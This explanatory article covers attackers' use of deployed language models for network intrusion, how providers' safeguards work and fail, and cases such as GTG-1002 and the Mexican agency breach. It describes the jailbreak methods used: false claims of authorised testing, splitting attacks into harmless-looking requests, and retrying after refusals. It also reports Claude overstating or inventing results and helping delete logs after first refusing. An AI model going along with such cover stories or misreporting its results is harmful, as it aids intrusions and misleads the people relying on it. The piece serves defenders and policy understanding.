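# Misuse of deployed language models for cyber intrusion and the failures of their safeguards

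## How a network intrusion works and where a model's safeguards act

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder does once inside. Much of the work is ordinary technical work, such as reading manuals, writing and fixing small programs, and going through long lists of machines. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of this work well, and since early 2024 AI companies and security firms have published many cases of attackers using them for it. Most of these cases involve deployed models, which outsiders can use through a chat product, a coding tool or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model). A safeguard is any measure by which a provider tries to prevent, detect or stop misuse of its model.

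In misuse, a person uses a model to attack, unlike in the 2026 incidents where models under test attacked outside organisations by themselves. In one, OpenAI's models reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three other organisations during security exercises.

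### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams mostly describe attacks using the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' actions maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups actions by tactic, which is the attacker's goal, and lists techniques for achieving each one. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and adds techniques that rely on AI. Older studies list 14 tactics because, until April 2026, MITRE treated hiding from defenders and disabling their security tools as a single tactic.

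A newcomer can understand most of a network intrusion through five stages instead of fifteen. A model can do a different kind of work in each of the five.

An intruder begins by choosing target organisations and finding out which of their machines face the internet, what software those machines run, and who works there. A model can write small programs that collect public records, read and sort those records in bulk, and suggest which machines look neglected.

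The attacker then has to get into the network. According to MITRE, two common routes are sending messages written to fool a particular person and exploiting weaknesses in public web servers. A model can write the messages fluently in the victim's language. It can also read code for flaws or turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The strongest models now do this technical work at a high level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra in the company's highest category of cyber risk because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

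The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds anything valuable. To reach one that does, the intruder has to explore the network, steal passwords, gain higher permissions and log in to other machines, often many times over. This takes more judgement than writing, because someone has to read the output of each command and decide what to try next in a network that no outsider has seen before.

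Copying data is simple, but knowing what to copy is harder when there are thousands of documents, perhaps in a language the intruder can't read. A model can translate, sort and summarise them. Some intruders destroy or encrypt the data instead, usually for ransom. Throughout the intrusion, the intruder also has to keep a way back in after a restart or a password change, control the captured machines remotely, and avoid notice. A model can write the programs that do this, and rewrite them when security software starts to recognise them.

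In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques to classify the activity of accounts banned by Anthropic, their employer. Far more of these users wanted help building and disguising malicious software than moving through a network they had already entered. The sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so it may not represent more careful attackers.

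Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it, in speed, scale or depth. It is easy to misjudge from a transcript, because a long, alarming answer may contain nothing an attacker couldn't find with a web search, while a dull script can save a skilled intruder a day.

### From chat model to agent

A chat model takes in text and returns text, so an attacker who uses one has to copy each command it suggests, run it, paste back the result and ask what to do next. The attack can go no faster than the attacker can read and type.

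An agent is a model that runs tools and commands in a loop towards a goal. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it access to tools, runs each command it proposes on a real computer, and feeds the output back as text so that the model can propose the next command. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal or something stops it. The model may be the same one that answers questions in the chat product. The scaffolding also records what has already happened and can carry the results of one stage of an attack into the next, so the person needs to step in only occasionally.

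Guru and colleagues think scaffolding will increasingly separate the dangerous attackers from the rest. Their best example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group received the maximum score on Anthropic's risk scale, yet it used a range of techniques comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how it chained the techniques together, and the edition of the MITRE catalogue that the study used had no entry for such chaining.

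### One request, two senders

Two people might each ask a model to check the same company's network for outdated software. One works for a testing firm that the company has hired to look for weaknesses, under a signed agreement that names the systems and the dates. The other has no permission and is looking for a way in. Both look for outdated software because a maker that fixes a flaw usually announces the fix, so anyone can look up the weakness in a machine that hasn't received it. The tester will include the machine in a report, while the intruder will use the weakness to break into it.

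If an authorised tester and an intruder type the same request, the model can't tell them apart from the text. The tester's authorisation is in a contract that the model never sees, so the model has to apply the same rule to both. At most, it can estimate what share of the people who send such a request are intruders. If a thousand people send it and ten of them mean harm, the model can either help everyone, including the ten intruders, or refuse everyone, including the 990 honest users. A more capable model may estimate the share more accurately, but it still can't tell which ten are the intruders.

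Providers acknowledge this dual-use problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code, which could lead to a repair or a break-in.

An intruder can claim to be a tester as easily as a tester can, so asking what a request is for does not reliably tell them apart. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show how much weight models have given to such claims. They wrote two requests for the same actions, collecting stored passwords from a cloud account and erasing the logs, but introduced them differently. Three leading models refused one version and carried out the other. This evidence comes from a single pair of prompts written by Irregular, a company whose business is testing AI models, though anyone with access to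 the same models could repeat the test.

Linder and colleagues prefer to base the decision on the technical content of the request. Their framework rates a request on how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Checking a body of code for common weaknesses completes little of an attack, so it rates low on that criterion. Asking for a working exploit as well rates higher, and asking the model to find victims and attack them rates highest. Technical content seems a better basis than stated purpose because it is harder to fake. However, the framework determines how much help to give an unknown user without identifying intruders, so a provider that allows the check for outdated software allows it for both senders.

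Linder and colleagues point out that many techniques in the MITRE catalogue have legitimate uses, so two requests with the same label may deserve different answers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) classifies writing a software fix as always harmless and releasing a worm, a program that spreads by itself, as always harmful. It classifies scanning a network, which falls between the two, according to its purpose.

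### The layers of safeguard

Providers therefore combine several safeguards, each using different information. A request passes through them in roughly the following order, although some run at the same time.

Verified access programmes check users before their first request and loosen cyber safeguards for those who have shown who they are and what work they do. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and is the only tier open to individuals, who must show a government identity document. The middle tier allows authorised attacks on a network for testing and is open only to organisations. A testing firm needs proof such as an industry accreditation, while an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest tier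 is for tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. All tiers forbid extortion and the mass destruction of data.

This is the only layer that uses information from outside the conversation, so it helps somewhat to separate the two senders. The tester's firm can apply, though it needs further approval before it may work for clients, while the intruder would have to fake a business. Approval covers an organisation and the accounts it designates, but it doesn't establish that a particular company agreed to a particular test on a particular day. Anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its privileges. People who never apply can still use the ordinary product, where protection depends on the remaining layers. Providers also use restricted release, reserving their strongest models, or those models' full cyber abilities,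 for selected users.

Next the request reaches the model, which may refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it what to turn down and rewarding it for doing so. The model can see the whole conversation, so an intruder who talks carelessly about victims will give himself away. However, it can't check anything the user says, and it normally can't see what the same person asked in other conversations. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to stop, often exploits one of these gaps. The attacker may invent a respectable role, or split the attack into pieces that each look harmless, which Linder and colleagues call request segmentation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training is not robust enough to rely on by itself.

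A classifier is a separate automatic check that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers, so a jailbreak that works on the model must also get past the classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each looking for one type of harm. When one fires, the company can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, or stop the answer. Verification lifts only some of these blocks. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved defenders could unlock uses such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but others, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands money), stayed blocked for everyone in the programme.

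A classifier that is itself a large language model is expensive. Checking every exchange with one as capable as the model it watches could double the cost, by the estimate of Kramár and colleagues. A probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which carry what it has worked out about the conversation so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest kind the score for a token is

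p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p passes a threshold, the provider can interrupt the answer halfway through. Google DeepMind's researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a full language model.

A probe can score every token, so it suits agents, whose sessions run long and may turn harmful at only one point. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI describe a simulated session in which a user passed off the destruction of a billing ledger as routine clean-up. Their probe flagged the request, but a language model checking the same text did not. They selected this example, and their probe also missed some of the jailbreaks they replayed against it. Kramár and colleagues report that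 their methods did little against attackers who keep adjusting their wording.

Even a better probe cannot distinguish a tester from an intruder if both send the same words in the same setting. The model computes its activations from the text, so the activations and the probe's score are the same for both. The provider can only choose where to put the threshold. A low threshold catches more intruders but also interrupts more testers. Kramár and colleagues consider cyber misuse an especially awkward case because harmful requests look so much like common defensive ones.

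Account monitoring covers behaviour over a longer period. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries together, a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. This can reveal an attack that was split into requests that each look harmless. The results still need interpreting, because an account that examines ten unrelated companies in a month might belong to an intruder or to a busy testing firm. Monitoring also requires stored conversations, so Anthropic generally requires data retention from verified users. The provider's records don't include anything the attacker does with another company's model or with an open-weight model on a private machine.

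If the evidence is strong enough, the provider bans the account. The banned user still has any code the model has already written and may return under another name. Anthropic says it has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, but outsiders have few ways to check how often they work.

The last layer is intelligence sharing. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic passes technical traces and findings to partners in government and industry, and compares its own records with what others report. This helps because a provider has the requests but usually cannot see the victim's network, while the victim has odd log entries but does not know that a model produced them. Sharing is slow and often happens after the data has been stolen. But the targeted company knows whether it hired anyone to test its network, which none of the earlier layers could determine from the text.

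## From writing help to a state espionage campaign, 2024 to November 2025

### What the first public cases looked like

Microsoft and OpenAI published an early result of such sharing on 14 February 2024. Microsoft had collected traces from computers and addresses that it already linked to known attackers, and OpenAI used these traces to look for the same attackers among its users. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describe five state-linked actors, meaning attackers who the investigators judged were working for a government or on its behalf. Two were Chinese, one was Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean.

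The groups asked for fairly ordinary things. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar, possibly for the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for experts on its country's nuclear programme and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails to such people. The Iranian group had the model write similar emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. One Chinese group wanted help with scripts, translation and research on companies. The other mostly used the model as a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and well-known people. It also asked for code that Microsoft thought might serve a malicious purpose, and the model refused.

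Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, then its leading model, gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public, non-AI tools. Earlier tests with outside security experts had supported the same conclusion.

Those findings are now dated, since they concerned people asking questions of a chat model. They also came from a narrow sample. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups at the time, and its method could only find attackers who used infrastructure it already knew. Both companies also sold the models they were assessing. Still, their modest conclusion is consistent with the basic requests they saw, and both expected attackers to keep experimenting.

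OpenAI held much the same view 20 months later. In October 2025 Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. He could speak only for the activity OpenAI could see, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that month, notes that attackers increasingly appeared to use several models for the same goal. By then Anthropic had already described a case that is hard to call incremental.

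### Extortion through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who stole data from organisations and demanded money to keep it private. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. In about a month the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

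The human gave the agent standing instructions that set out preferred methods and included a cover story about authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. The human also set the campaign's aim and, according to Anthropic's later account, started from remote-access connections that were already compromised.

Claude did much of the remaining work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones. During live intrusions it picked out important machines, collected passwords and helped the attacker reach further into the network. When security software caught a program, Claude wrote a better-disguised version. It then sorted the stolen records, which ranged from patient files to export-controlled defence documents, and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It also wrote each victim a ransom note with threats suited to the victim's industry.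 The attacker didn't encrypt anything, so the only threat was to publish the stolen records.

The sorting and pricing may matter more than the break-ins. A lone criminal with stolen files from 17 organisations would normally need weeks to read them and would probably miss the most damaging parts. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person with an agent could now do what might have taken a team. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes him as saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

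Three months later Anthropic used the same case as a contrast, saying that humans were still "very much in the loop". Both descriptions may fit some part of the campaign. But the company's labels for autonomy clearly change with the comparison it is making, and the list of tasks is a better guide to how autonomous the operation was.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not name the victims. The company labels the attack plans and ransom notes it published as simulated, so they illustrate the case but can't prove it. The victims and the partners who received technical traces could check parts of the account. Anthropic's staff apparently found the campaign by searching for misuse by hand, which suggests that its automatic safeguards had missed it. The company then banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

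### Job fraud, ransomware for sale and a campaign in Vietnam

The August report also described North Korean operatives who seemed to have few skills of their own. They used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and then to do the work. Claude wrote their career histories, prepared them for interviews, and later produced their code and messages to colleagues. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. The wages help fund North Korea's weapons programmes, and the FBI estimates that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

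This is fraud more than intrusion, since the employer gives the worker access. Anthropic included it because it suggests that such workers may now need less training. North Korea used to prepare them for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. According to Anthropic, these operatives could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude. The company inferred this from their questions, some of which were very elementary. That is reasonable evidence, but people ask about what they don't know, so their questions tend to make them look less able than they are.

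In the report's third main case, a seller in the United Kingdom, GTG-5004, had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, in packages costing $400 to $1,200. The software could encrypt files and evade some security products, but the seller seemed unable to program the encryption or fix faults in it without Claude. Anthropic identifies no victims, so the case is evidence that an unskilled person could make and market the software, but it gives little information about the damage the software did.

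In a shorter case, a Russian-speaking developer who already understood Windows internals also relied on Claude to write malware. Copies turned up on a public malware-scanning service within two hours of Claude producing the code. This evidence comes from outside Anthropic's own records and suggests that someone was already using the malware.

In October 2024, Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, before the group had sent any requests. The group abandoned the other two. The bans kept it off Claude, but its wider campaign continued and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims.

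The August report also describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. These are state-level targets, a term that covers government bodies, militaries, embassies and operators of critical infrastructure. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 tactics then in the MITRE catalogue, mostly by writing programs and analysing results for a person who carried out the attack. Anthropic's staff again found the activity by searching for it. So before the autumn of 2025, a probable state-linked actor had used Claude against another country's government and a criminal had used it as an agent inside victims' networks, and the next case combined the two.

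### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automatic detection systems flagged suspicious activity, and the company's investigators took over. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress under oath that the system flagged the activity within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's published record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Over ten days the investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November.

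The group, GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

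The attackers had built software around Claude Code that could attack several targets at once. A person entered a target, and the software split the work into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and tracked the results. Claude explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. It also kept written records so that an operator could resume an attack days later or pass it to a colleague. Most of the other software was open-source, of the kind that legitimate security testers use. Graham testified that none of the attack techniques was fundamentally new.

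Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The operators got past these refusals by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests and giving Claude small jobs that looked routine one at a time. They also hid where their connections came from and spread the attack over many accounts, which made monitoring harder because no single account contained the whole attack.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, approved using stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025) estimates four to six such decisions for each target. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, extracting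 and sorting the contents of a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's.

Anthropic concluded from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. In its shorter post, Anthropic first put the rate at thousands per second, then corrected it a day later. Either rate is too fast for someone typing, which shows that software was sending the requests, but not how much of the judgement came from the model and how much the attackers had already written into their scaffolding. Anthropic also reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text. This is more direct evidence of the model's part, since it is what one would expect if Claude was analysing stolen material and not explaining things to a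 reader.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every claimed success, which used up some of the time they had saved. In 2025 Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

After the investigation, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It expected other attackers to adopt the same methods. Its later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyber operations as one of seven areas of misuse.

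### The dispute over the evidence

Security specialists disagreed sharply about the November report, and much of the criticism concerned what it left out. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which firms usually include when they describe an attack. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in the report that defenders could act on and said that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compares the report with one published in October 2025 by the security firm Volexity. Volexity also concluded that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, based on signs such as the group's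 nonsensical decisions and the pace of its campaigns, but it published technical traces with its findings.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham testified that other leading AI companies were among the recipients. This partly answers the complaint, because the recipients can defend themselves and check some of Anthropic's account, but everyone else still has to take it on trust.

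Even a full list of indicators would not test the most interesting claim, which is about how much of the work the model did. A network address may help show who connected to a victim's system, but the evidence of the model's share is in Anthropic's records of the conversations. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI really sped up compared with standard tools, where the model failed, and how often people had to step in.

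It also isn't clear what the 80 to 90% figure is a percentage of. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and then puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". The shorter post applies it to the campaign, and Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's tasks. A share of tasks and a share of effort can differ widely. Klein told CyberScoop that humans built the scaffolding and that this was the hardest part, but a percentage of tactical work presumably excludes it.

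The exact number matters for uplift. Suppose that a is the share of the work done by the model, measured by the time a person would have needed for it, and that the operator's time is what limits the campaign. The operator can then get through

1 / (1 − a)

times as much work as before. With a at 80% that is five times as much, and at 90% it is ten times, which roughly matches Anthropic's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. At 50% it is only twice as much. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* concludes that the importance of the case doesn't depend on whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work. This seems right about the direction of travel, but a doubling and a tenfold increase would be quite different problems for defenders.

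The academics interviewed by Live Science differ mainly over whether the coordination was new. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw a hybrid of human direction and advanced automation, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the need to correct false results, but thought the autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was worried because the AI largely coordinated them.

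In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubts that a model would give attackers nearly everything they want when ordinary users get obstruction and invented answers. Anthropic's account at least partly addresses this doubt. The attackers got invented answers too, and they put a lot of work into scaffolding and a cover story before they got anything useful. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a weaker claim than the one in Anthropic's shorter post, which described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

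Others suspected the company's motives. After the US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for urgent AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China*, 2025). LeCun feared that such studies would lead governments to regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest of his own, since Meta was a leading publisher of open models. Daniel Card, another security specialist, dismissed the report as a marketing stunt.

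Anthropic gains from some of the report's conclusions. It sells Claude to cybersecurity companies, and the report advises defenders to use more AI. In Congress, Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a policy the company already favoured. But the report also reflects badly on Anthropic, because it admits that a paying customer's cover story got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude then helped break into companies and government agencies.

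Congressional scrutiny added little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the figure of 80 to 90% in its letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but the letter's only sources are the company's report and an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lying under oath is riskier than lying in a report, but the testimony came from the same company. At the hearing, Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, said that government-backed attackers had until recently used AI mostly for routine help, but that over the past year Google had found malicious programs in real operations that called on language models while running. That use differs from GTG-1002's, and Google also sells security products, but his testimony gives some support from another provider that attackers are moving beyond writing help.

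### The attribution to China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the attackers used to hide their connections. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked roughly from nine to six China time, stopped for lunch, took weekends off and seemed to be inactive on a Chinese public holiday.

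The working hours are the weakest evidence for attributing the attack to China, because any organisation in the region might keep them and a careful impostor could copy them. Shared infrastructure is usually much stronger evidence, but Anthropic published none, and Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China. MITRE describes the attacker more cautiously in its catalogue, as having a "likely China nexus".

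China rejected the accusation. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called it "unfounded speculation" and said that China opposes all cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports his statement and notes that independent agencies had not yet confirmed the attribution. A Foreign Ministry spokesman also said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

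Some specialists wondered why a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker could watch everything it did. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something in-house. She suggested that it wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but it fits badly with the trouble the group took to hide its connections and spread its work over many accounts. Graham said the attackers used Claude because it was better at coding and at working as an agent than what they had at home. He attributed that gap to US limits on chip exports, which supports Anthropic's policy argument, but attackers would have reason to use the best tool they could get whatever caused the gap.

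### Telling role-play from reality

John Scott-Railton is a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. In a news report carried by Insurance Journal, he said that models have to be able to distinguish "what's actually going on with the ethics of a situation" from the role-play that hackers and others invent. He added that the problem is not limited to Claude. The problem also remains regardless of who the attackers were.

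The record supports him. The extortionist had already claimed to be an authorised tester, and Anthropic had published that fact weeks before it detected GTG-1002 using much the same story. The trick was still hard to block because honest testers say the same thing. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly, but that would also flag every company checking its own defences.

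A model might be better at spotting a false claim of contracted testing if it could see more of the targets. Simultaneous attempts on a bank, a chemical manufacturer and several governments are hard to explain as contracted testing, but the attackers' scaffolding kept Claude from seeing them together. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. By then the group had entered a handful of networks, and the evidence suggests that it had handed its access to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the networks.

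## The breach of Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026

In late December 2025, about six weeks after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, an unknown attacker began using Claude to break into Mexican public bodies. The attacker copied roughly 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. These figures come from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that sells cybersecurity products. Gambit published a first account in late February 2026, which Bloomberg reported, and a longer technical report on 10 April. The attacker had left conversations with Claude exposed on the internet, which gave people outside the AI companies a rare chance to read what an intruder asked for and how the model answered.

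### How the conversations came to light

Gambit's researchers were trying new ways of observing attackers online when they found public traces of several active or recent attacks. One set contained long conversations with Claude about Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an early version of Bloomberg's story, reports that Gambit released the research when it announced that it had raised $61 million. Three veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, founded the company. A frightening case benefits a start-up that is just introducing itself to customers, so it matters whether anyone else has seen the evidence.

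At least one other firm has read the attacker's own records. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes conversations between the attacker and an agent running on Claude, found on a server that the attacker had failed to secure. The details matched the press reports, and the indicators of compromise in a later, fuller report confirmed that Trend Micro had been tracking the same attacker. Anthropic had declined to publish such indicators for GTG-1002. Trend Micro sells security products too, and the two firms may have read some of the same files. Still, two firms have read this attacker's records, whereas only Anthropic had the GTG-1002 conversations.

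The conversations are better evidence of what the attacker asked for than of what the attacker achieved, because Claude could have reported false successes, as it had to GTG-1002's operators.

### Dates, victims and denials

Published accounts agree on the outline of the case but differ on details, including its dates. In February, Bloomberg wrote that the activity started in December and continued for about a month. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Gambit's April report, says the attacker prepared in November, started in earnest in late December and continued until mid-February, about seven weeks of intrusion. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, which fits SOCRadar's dates only if it includes some of the preparation. According to the conversations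 Trend Micro read, the attacker got into six government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January.

Sources also differ on the number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives Gambit's February count as ten agencies and a financial institution, while the April report lists nine public bodies. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organisations and a water utility. Some of the difference may come from how each source counts a state government. In Jalisco alone, the attacker reportedly planted hidden software across 20 state agencies.

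The attacker may have been one person or a group. SOCRadar describes a single operator, Live Science a small group, and Trend Micro a Spanish-speaking individual or group. Gambit has not named anyone, but its researchers don't believe the attacker had ties to a foreign government.

The table lists the losses in Gambit's April report, as SOCRadar summarises them, alongside the responses in Bloomberg's February coverage. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) contains the later version of that coverage, which includes the tax authority's denial.

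| Public body | Losses according to Gambit | Response in February |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; access to 305 servers | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records; tens of millions more within reach, by estimate | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
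| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property owner records | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach; said it affected only federal networks |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas | Intrusion into the system that manages user accounts | No immediate comment |
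| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | Intrusion into its email server | Not among the bodies Bloomberg named |

The denials deserve some weight because only these bodies can check Gambit's claims against their own systems. But an agency that has lost its citizens' data also has reasons to say little. The tax authority's clean logs are weaker evidence than usual because the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs. Jalisco's denial is the hardest to reconcile with the April report, which includes details of the state's servers. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but Bloomberg could not establish whether they meant this attack.

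The 195 million taxpayer records can't all belong to different living people, because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. They presumably include companies, people who have died and duplicates. If all 150 gigabytes were taxpayer records, each would average less than 800 bytes, or a few lines of text. Unless the attacker compressed the files, that looks more like database entries than complete tax returns. Such entries may be enough for identity theft, which Gambit thinks was the aim. According to SOCRadar, the attacker built a way to query the tax authority's live data and a system that used it to forge tax certificates. Gambit did not know in February what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

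### Refusal, then compliance

The attacker asked Claude to test the tax authority's network for weaknesses, and added rules about deleting logs and command history. Claude initially responded correctly, calling those rules red flags. According to a transcript Gambit gave to Bloomberg, it added, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." (A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays to people who report flaws in its systems.) The attacker eventually got past the refusals with a false claim of authorised testing and a detailed set of prepared instructions.

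Live Science reports that the attacker needed 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards. SOCRadar instead gives 40 minutes as the time between Claude's first refusal and the moment the attacker could run commands on a live government server. If SOCRadar is right, Claude stopped refusing in less than 40 minutes, because it also had to write and correct the exploit in that time.

An honest tester would not have sent the same request because, as Claude itself pointed out, a tester has to document the work for the client and has no reason to erase the evidence. Claude had found a real sign of an intruder in the text and then helped the same person anyway.

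Part of the explanation is that a refusal stops one answer and leaves the user free to try again. Suppose that Claude refuses a harmful request with probability r each time the attacker rewords it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − r^k.

If Claude refuses 90% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and this probably favours the attacker, who learns from each refusal, especially when the model explains what in the request led it to refuse. One success can be enough, because the attacker keeps any working code the model has written.

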